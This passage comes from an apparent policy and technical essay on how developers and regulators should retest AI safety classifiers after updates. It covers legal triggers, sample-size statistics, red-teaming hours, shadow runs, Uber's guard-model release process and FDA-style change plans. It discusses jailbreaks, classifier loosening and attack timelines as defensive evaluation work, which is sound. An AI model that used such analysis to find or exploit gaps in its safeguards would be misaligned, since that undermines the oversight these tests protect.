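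The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, which METR quotes, appear to have broader coverage. They require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk "continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle", with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. Loosening a classifier could reasonably count as a key decision about mitigation, though this is an interpretation because the quoted text doesn't mention classifiers.

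The AI Act uses a different test for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Because this rule applies to the whole system, adding a new safety classifier could count as a substantial modification. But a general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so this rule, though it fits classifiers best, often won't apply to the products discussed here.

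SB 53 is closer to the models-only approach. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Replacing a separate classifier doesn't change the model, so on a plain reading it would not require a new report. A developer that changed the model's weights to make it refuse more requests would have a stronger reason to publish one, even if the effect on users was the same.

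The law may still apply to classifiers indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that commits in its framework to retesting updated classifiers would have to do so. But Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The promises about classifiers in its Responsible Scaling Policy are voluntary, and don't become legal duties unless Anthropic repeats them in those documents.

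The table compares the rules. The third column is interpretation, except in the rows for Anthropic's two documents, which refer to safeguards directly.

| Document | Model change that triggers action | Classifier change that triggers action | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards report, May 2025 | Novel or significantly different model | Lasting change that could materially affect the safety argument | Before release for models; within 30 days for safeguards | Responsible Scaling Officer |
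| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Public release of a significantly more capable model | Noteworthy change to a safeguard described in a Risk Report | On release for models; generally the next Risk Report for safeguards | Company leaders; outside reviewers in some cases |
| METR's example framework, November 2025 | New model, or material change to an existing one | Material change to the configuration or to the assumptions behind accepting the risk | Before release, then whenever a material change occurs | The developer, with outside evaluators for some models |
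| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change affecting compliance or purpose | The same | New assessment after the change | The provider or an outside assessment body, depending on the system |
| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | None, unless the developer's own framework includes one | On or before release | The developer |

In June 2026, Anthropic promised to share the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks. This adds an outside check on some classifier updates, but it is unclear whether it covers updates that make a classifier more permissive.

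### Should classifier updates face lighter duties?

Classifiers change far more often than models, and a full reassessment each time could take more work than it was worth. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards. Repeating that test for weekly classifier updates would take about 3,850 hours a year. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's redesigned classifiers, and repeating that every week would take about 90,000 hours a year. Few people have the skills for this work, and most of them would be testing tiny changes.

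Delaying repairs can also be dangerous. Suppose a rule required two weeks of testing before any repair could be deployed, and six effective universal jailbreaks became public in a year, one after another. Attackers would have a working jailbreak on at least 84 days that year. Anthropic's 2025 safety argument allowed for only 36 to 73 such days, so it would no longer hold, even though the rule was meant to protect the evidence for it. Retraining and evaluation take only hours, so most of the delay would come from the rule.

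Strict reassessment requirements might also discourage improvements. If a developer had to pay for months of testing before it could correct a classifier that blocked questions about mitochondria, it might leave the fault in place. It might also launch with looser rules to avoid having to revise them later.

These are good reasons to let a company deploy an urgent repair before it has finished testing, but they don't justify exempting all classifier updates. An update can weaken protection, and even a repair for a known jailbreak can cause negative flips. Many updates also aren't urgent. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened its biology classifier to spare users needless fallbacks. If it had waited another two weeks for outside red-teaming, students and patients would have kept getting answers from a weaker model during that time. The delay would have mattered to them, but it would not have left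 a known jailbreak open.

Whether a change adds or removes blocks is a better reason to relax reassessment duties than its urgency. If a developer adds a new classifier, keeps the old one running and lets either block a request, every request that the old one blocked stays blocked. Lowering the blocking threshold has the same effect when the classifier makes the final decision. In both cases, the developer mainly needs to check how many more harmless requests the system now refuses. Raising the threshold can only remove blocks, so the developer should measure again what gets through. Retraining can both add and remove blocks, even if the developer only meant to make the classifier stricter.

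Another risk of lighter duties for small changes is that the changes add up. If a company raises the threshold of the invented classifier from earlier, whose harmful scores centre on 3, from 2.33 to 3.09 in four equal steps, each step lowers the detection rate by six to eight percentage points. A company that reviews only changes that lower detection by ten points or more would review none of these steps, although together they reduce detection from 75% to 46%. Comparing each version with the last one that received a full assessment would prevent this, because the second step would then show a loss of about 13 points and trigger a review.

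If strict duties apply only to models, developers have an incentive to avoid them by relying more on classifiers. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for relying on classifiers so heavily with Fable 5, including that a classifier can be repaired much faster than a model. But the more a product's safety depends on its classifiers, the weaker the case for exempting them from checks that apply to the model.

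Automation may make the argument from cost less important. An October 2026 entry in Anthropic's published safety roadmap describes automated red-teaming of three generations of the company's production classifiers within 24 to 48 hours. Developers could run a test that takes a day or two before most planned updates and almost immediately after urgent ones. Anthropic's planned measures for models that can automate research also include the more ambitious goal of making its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its established bug bounties combined.

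Automated tests would not entirely replace skilled people. When the government institutes improved a jailbreak automatically, they started with one that already partly worked. An automated attacker may also miss the same attacks as the classifier, especially if the same company built both. A developer could reasonably run automated tests on every update and reserve human red-teaming for loosened rules, new designs and changes that have built up since the last full assessment. It could also agree with a regulator in advance on its planned changes and how to test them, as makers of medical devices can.

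## What would an adequate test of a classifier revision include?

There seems to be no published standard for testing a new version of a safety classifier, but researchers and companies have described most of the steps one would need. Suppose a company's biology classifier refuses 0.5% of harmless conversations, and the company wants to cut this to 0.1%. It retrains the classifier on more harmless biology questions and sets a new threshold. Before releasing the new version, the company has to work out which parts of its safety argument still hold and collect new evidence for the rest.

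### Finding the claims that the change affects

The company can start with its safety case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) contains one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help an untrained person cause large-scale harm. The developer relies on refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans and rewards for reporting jailbreaks. The main claim is that the expected harm stays below a set limit. Smaller claims support it, each with its evidence listed.

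If the company's safety case had the same structure, the revision would affect it as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Only one route to harm matters | Experts' reading of tests of the model's dangerous abilities | None |
| The test requests resemble an attacker's | Expert judgement | None, unless the rules for what counts as harmful also change |
| The testers are more skilled and better motivated than untrained attackers | Their credentials and pay | None |
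| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones in use | A comparison of the two configurations | Unsupported until the company tests the new classifier |
| The estimate of time that attackers lose to account bans is cautious | A separate test of how hard it is to get a new account | Partly affected |
| If the safeguards failed completely, the developer could react in time | A simulation | Partly affected |
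| The safeguards will stay in place or improve | Company policy | Needs new evidence |
| The estimated risk is below the limit | A calculation from the other results | Needs recalculating |

Some of these effects are indirect. In the example, the system logs each blocked request, and users who keep making suspicious requests lose their accounts. A classifier that flags less therefore leads to fewer bans, although new accounts are as hard to get as before. The developer also trains its classifiers on jailbreaks that the output classifier identified, so a weaker output classifier would supply fewer examples for the next repair. The simulation of a complete failure doesn't depend on how good the classifier is, but if the risk starts closer to the limit, the developer has less time to react.

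Clymer and colleagues also show how to calculate the effect of a change in safeguards on risk. If an attacker can use Q answers a day, r answers take r/Q days with an unprotected model and r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards, where E(r) is the time spent getting past them. Suppose a weapon project needs 90 answers at three a day, which would take 30 days without safeguards. If red-teaming showed that the old safeguards added 60 days, the project would take 90 days. If the revised safeguards add only 20, it would take 50. If 5% of would-be attackers would persist for 90 days and 15% for 50, and everyone who gets all the answers succeeds, the revision would triple the number of successes.

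The hypothetical developer updates its classifiers every 24 hours, so a version may be replaced before red-teamers have finished attacking it. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the updates continue during the test and keep the red-teaming going after release. The results then describe the whole process of attack and repair, and they can cover later repairs of the same kind but not a deliberate loosening of the classifiers. The evidence that safeguards will "be kept in place" or improve consists of the developer's policies and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them, neither of which would show whether a retrained classifier had become weaker.

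Finding the affected claims by hand is slow, and engineers in other fields have tried to automate it. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes a method that automatically highlights some effects of a change. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022), Cheng, Doan and colleagues tagged the parts of a safety argument and expressed each piece of evidence as a measurement or a logical formula, so that engineers can search the argument for evidence invalidated by a change. Their example was the camera-based emergency brake of a factory vehicle.

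The closest proposal for AI systems is in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026). In this framework, each piece of evidence has a record of the configuration it came from, an expiry date, and a list of the components it depends on. Changing a component invalidates only the evidence that depends on it. For the biology classifier, the lists would show that the old red-teaming results depend on the classifier's weights and threshold, while the tests of the unprotected model depend on neither. Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

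The list of dependencies has to include the parts of the system that use the classifier's output. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an updated component may need only local checks if it still meets the specification that other components rely on. If retraining shifts a classifier's scores, it no longer meets that specification wherever a threshold was set using the old scores.

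### How many prompts are enough?

The first tests use material the company already has. It runs the old and new versions of the classifier on a regression set, a fixed list of labelled harmful and harmless prompts, and then replays jailbreaks that got past earlier versions. Both tests are easy to repeat, but the company needs enough prompts to support the figure it wants to claim.

Suppose the new classifier blocks all 299 harmful prompts in a test, and the prompts are independent. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The company can therefore rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no misses. If the classifier misses one prompt, the company needs 473 prompts rather than 299 to rule out a rate above 1%.

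Prompts that are variations on one another aren't independent tests. Suppose 300 prompts use ten jailbreaks, with 30 prompts each, and each jailbreak works either on all its prompts or on none. The company has then in effect run ten tests, and zero misses rule out only a miss rate above about 26%.

Checking the false-positive rate takes even more prompts because the target is so low. If the classifier flags 10 of 10,000 harmless conversations, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100 flags in 100,000 conversations, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

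To compare the two versions, the company runs both on the same harmful prompts and counts negative flips (newly missed prompts) and newly caught ones. Suppose that on 10,000 prompts it finds 60 newly missed and 40 newly caught. McNemar's test asks whether such a split could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 9,900 prompts on which the versions agree:

(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4

This gives a p-value of about 0.046, meaning that if each changed prompt were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4.6% of the time. An exact calculation, without the approximation behind McNemar's formula, gives 5.7%. Many researchers treat anything below 5% as significant, so they would count the first result, but not the second, as evidence that the new version is slightly worse. The company shouldn't let its decision depend on which side of 5% the result falls.

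The size of the loss is more useful. Detection fell by 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no loss to a loss of 0.4 points. If the company had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 0.5 points, this version would pass.

With a smaller test, the company might have seen no problem. On 1,000 prompts, the same rates would give about six newly missed prompts and four newly caught, with a p-value of about 0.53. Those results are compatible with anything from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 0.8, so they would not show that nothing had changed. The version would fail the half-point rule until the company tested more prompts.

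McNemar's test can also fail to detect a large change. If the revised classifier newly missed 600 prompts and newly caught 600 others, the statistic would be zero. The company therefore also needs to read the newly missed prompts and check whether many of them share a technique.

These calculations assume that the test prompts are a random sample, so they predict how the classifier will do on more prompts from the same source, not on attacks that nobody has invented yet. An attacker looks for a technique that the source doesn't contain and can reuse it once it works. A miss rate below 0.1% on 3,000 known prompts therefore puts no limit on how often a new technique will succeed. Replayed attacks are also biased, because their inventors chose them for working on an older version.

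### New attacks on the new version

Only people or automated attackers working on the new classifier can show how hard it is to find a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest recording, for each tester, how many harmful requests get useful answers after each hour of work. The company could compare these counts for the old and new versions, which would show a loss of robustness even if nobody broke either version completely.

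They also set out conditions for a fair test. Testers should have at least as much information and as many resources as the attackers in question, including access to jailbreaks sold online. They should be paid more when they succeed and own no shares in the developer. The developer shouldn't train the classifier on their attacks except through its normal process for fixing vulnerabilities, because the classifier could otherwise learn those testers' habits and look stronger than it is. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* adds that third parties should either gather the evidence or assess the developer's.

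A similar calculation applies to hours of testing. If testers are equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in any hour, and finding one takes m hours on average, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−T/m). This falls to 5% when T is about three times m. A developer who wants to claim in a safety case that finding one takes at least 50 hours on average therefore needs about 150 hours of testing with no success. The 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak would support a claim of about 25 hours.

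The assumption behind these figures favors the company, because testers learn as they go. Fifty people who each spend three hours may find less than one person who spends 150. Skill matters too. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. A safety case should therefore give the number of testers, their experience and the time each one spent, as well as the total hours.

Testers also have to spend the hours on one version of the classifier, so the company should leave it unchanged during this test, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-5.6.

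### Trying the new version on live traffic

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), from Uber, is the most complete published account of how a company releases a revision. It describes a system that keeps the company's AI agents to their intended tasks, so that a ride-booking assistant doesn't give medical advice. One guard model serves many agents. It checks each message against written lists of what the agent may and may not do, then allows or blocks it. Most updates change the lists but not the guard model.

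An update goes through these steps:

1. Staff copy the current lists and edit the copy, so the version in use stays the same.
2. They test the copy on three pools of examples. The golden pool has clear cases that every version should get right. The adversarial pool has jailbreaks, attempts to override the agent's instructions and difficult borderline cases. The production pool is a sample of real traffic. The copy has to reach preset standards on all three.
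3. An independent reviewer approves the update.
4. The new version runs in shadow mode, where it judges real messages but the old version still makes the decisions.
5. The new version starts blocking messages in a limited rollout.
6. It replaces the old version. If Uber finds a regression during the rollout, it stops and keeps or restores the old version.

Uber separates the examples that prompted an edit from those it uses to accept the edit. It also keeps near-duplicates and variations from the same attack campaign in the same set, so an update can't pass just by fixing examples its editors had already seen. On Pal and colleagues' benchmark, one round of editing raised detection of requests outside an agent's job from 83.3% to 93.5%. Because the editors had studied the earlier version's mistakes, the researchers also checked the gain on examples that had played no part in the editing.

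Real messages come without labels, so Uber has a stronger model judge them without seeing the guard model's decision. Independent reviewers then settle disagreements between the two models and check some cases where the models agree, since both could be wrong.

The golden pool covers only behaviour that staff thought to include, the adversarial pool contains only known attacks, and the production pool may contain very few serious attacks. The process Pal and colleagues describe has no red-teaming step, in which people would invent new attacks on the new version. They also say that their results don't establish complete protection against attacks spread over several messages. A company with a biology classifier could adopt the same steps, but it would need to add red-teaming before the shadow run.

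Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a single number for how much a system's decisions have changed. It is the share of requests that have a different outcome under the new version:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. In the paired test above, the outcome changed for 100 of 10,000 prompts, so D is 1%. The researchers recommend testing each update on a permanent regression set and a fresh set of prompts that differ from the old ones. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't report how well the statistic works in practice.

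As they point out, D doesn't show whether a change was good or bad, and it can't detect a different answer if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, when Anthropic moved flagged biology questions from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, a question that went to a fallback model both before and after the move would have added nothing to D.

A serious loss on live traffic can also have little effect on D. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.1% changes the outcome for about 4,000 of a million harmless conversations. If the new classifier also lets through 100 harmful conversations that the old one blocked, D rises only from 0.40% to 0.41%.

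The shadow run is still valuable because it narrows down which conversations experts need to read. In this example, the 100 harmful conversations are among the 4,100 that only the old version would have blocked. If experts read a random 200 of these, they should find about five harmful ones, whereas they would probably find none in a random 200 from all traffic. But attackers in a shadow run are still responding to the old classifier's decisions, so the company can't see how they would adapt to the new one.

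A limited rollout can reveal slow responses, software faults and complaints about refusals, but it includes too few harmful requests to measure the miss rate. If 1% of a million conversations go to the new version and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the rollout will contain about one harmful conversation.

To be able to roll back an update, the company has to keep the old classifier together with its threshold, written rules and routing. Restoring only the old weights could create a combination that nobody has tested. A rollback also reopens the gaps the new version closed, and attackers keep any answers they already have.

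The table lists published examples of each step.

| Step | Published use |
|---|---|
| Impact analysis on a safety case | No clear example for a deployed safety classifier |
| Regression set | Sangfor and Uber, before each update |
| Replay of old attacks | Anthropic in May 2025, OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra |
| New red-teaming | Anthropic for each step of its classifier redesign, AISI in its rounds on GPT-5.6 |
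| Shadow run | Anthropic in December 2025, Uber |
| Limited rollout with rollback | Uber |

Companies may do more testing than they publish. For example, Anthropic released its August 2026 biology revision on its own products before the cloud services, but didn't say whether it was using the delay as a test.

### Which changes need which tests?

Running every step for every update would be wasteful. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a paper on autonomous systems, suggests prioritizing which evidence to renew based on the resources this takes and the evidence's importance to safety. It proposes automating support for low-impact claims and reserving manual work for high-stakes ones. The following scheme applies that idea to classifiers.

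| Change | Tests before release | Human red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, same scores | Count the harmless requests that the system would newly block | Not needed if the classifier makes the final decision |
| Higher threshold, same scores | Count the harmful prompts that would newly get through, then do a shadow run | Needed if the safety case says how long an attack takes |
| Data refresh with the same rules and design | Regression set, old attacks, automated new attacks and a shadow run | Needed when losses since the last full test reach a set limit |
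| New rules | Relabel the test prompts, then do the tests for a data refresh, with experts reading newly allowed requests | Needed, with a focus on the new exceptions |
| New architecture | All the steps, plus tests of speed and of what happens when a component fails | A full exercise, as for a first release |
| Emergency patch | The reported jailbreak, variations on it, and a short regression test | Within days of release |

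*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it "almost certain" that changes to machine-learning components, which would include a data refresh, will need additional checks, partly to make sure that they haven't introduced unintended behaviour. It expects developers to reuse some of the evidence from the original development.

When new rules change the correct answers, staff should relabel the test prompts before they see how the new classifier scores them. Otherwise they might decide that a prompt is harmless because the classifier let it through.

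The biology revision in the example combines a data refresh with a new threshold. The company should run all the tests for a data refresh, and it should add human red-teaming if its safety case depends on how long attacks take.

An unchanged classifier also needs new tests, because attackers improve. For this reason, AISI recommends a plan for regular reassessment, and Srivastava's expiry dates would have the same effect.

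Keeping the records up to date may become the harder part. Traditional safety cases rely on people to manage each change, but *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that AI systems may change too fast for anyone to maintain a safety case by hand. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose software that updates a safety case after each round of testing, and a registry where oversight bodies could compare versions. If a classifier changes weekly, a registry would at least let outsiders see which version of it a published result applies to.

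### Approving changes in advance

Medical device makers face a similar problem when they want to retrain diagnostic software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already cleared. Since 2022, US law has allowed them to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without applying again each time.

In its guidance for AI-enabled software, the FDA asks for three things in a plan for changes. The maker should describe the changes it intends to make. It should explain how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it, including the standards a new version must meet. It should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes and explain how it will control the risks. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or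 effectiveness.

A developer could write a similar plan for its biology classifier. The plan might allow weekly retraining under the same rules for what counts as harmful if detection on a secret test set falls by no more than half a point from the last fully tested version. It could also allow new thresholds within a stated range. Rewriting the rules would fall outside the plan, as a new medical purpose would for a device. Committing to these limits early would make it harder for the developer to relax them after a disappointing result.

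Test results are a weaker guide to future performance for classifiers than for medical software, because classifiers face attackers. Tumours don't adapt to the software that detects them, so the results are a fair guide if next year's patients resemble those in the test. Attackers deliberately look for requests unlike those in the test, so a classifier could meet every standard in its plan and fail against a new jailbreak the next day. Publishing the test prompts would also help attackers, whereas a device maker can describe its tests openly without making disease harder to detect.

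A plan for classifiers would therefore have to require new attacks as well as a fixed test set. It could specify how many hours outside red-teamers must spend on each major version, how skilled they must be and what result stops the release. It would also need an end date, since attackers might learn to beat the approved design faster than expected. Someone would have to approve the plan, too. The FDA can keep a device off the market, but no regulator has an equivalent process for safety classifiers.

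### Urgent repairs

The strongest practical objection to this testing is that a known jailbreak stays open while the company tests the repair. But skipping tests can let a new gap go undetected. Suppose one more day of testing would catch a new gap, as serious as the known one, that would otherwise go unnoticed for 30 days. If the repair has more than a one in 30 chance of opening such a gap, the extra day prevents more exposure on average than it causes. If attackers would find only half of these gaps, the chance has to be above one in 15.

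The company can often avoid this choice by adding a second classifier for the new jailbreak and keeping the old one running, so that everything the old one blocks stays blocked. Running both takes more computing power and produces more false positives, since each classifier adds its own. The company can merge the two later, after a full test.

How long a repair can wait also depends on how quickly attackers can do harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that defeated all of a system's safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because an untrained person needs a long time to build a weapon. A day of testing would matter little in that case. But they warn that their approach may not work for harms that take only a few days, and leave that problem open. If a jailbreak lets people produce working cyberattacks within hours,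 the developer may have to deploy a barely tested patch, or restrict access to the model until it has tested one.

Developers can do some of the testing before an emergency. Clymer and colleagues propose evaluating the repair process. When one tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several variations on it and gives each to a different tester. The developer then measures how many harmful requests these testers can get answered before the next update stops them. Clymer and colleagues also recommend practice drills before release. A company that has done this knows roughly how long its repairs take and how often they fail, which gives it some basis for deciding how much testing the next patch can skip.
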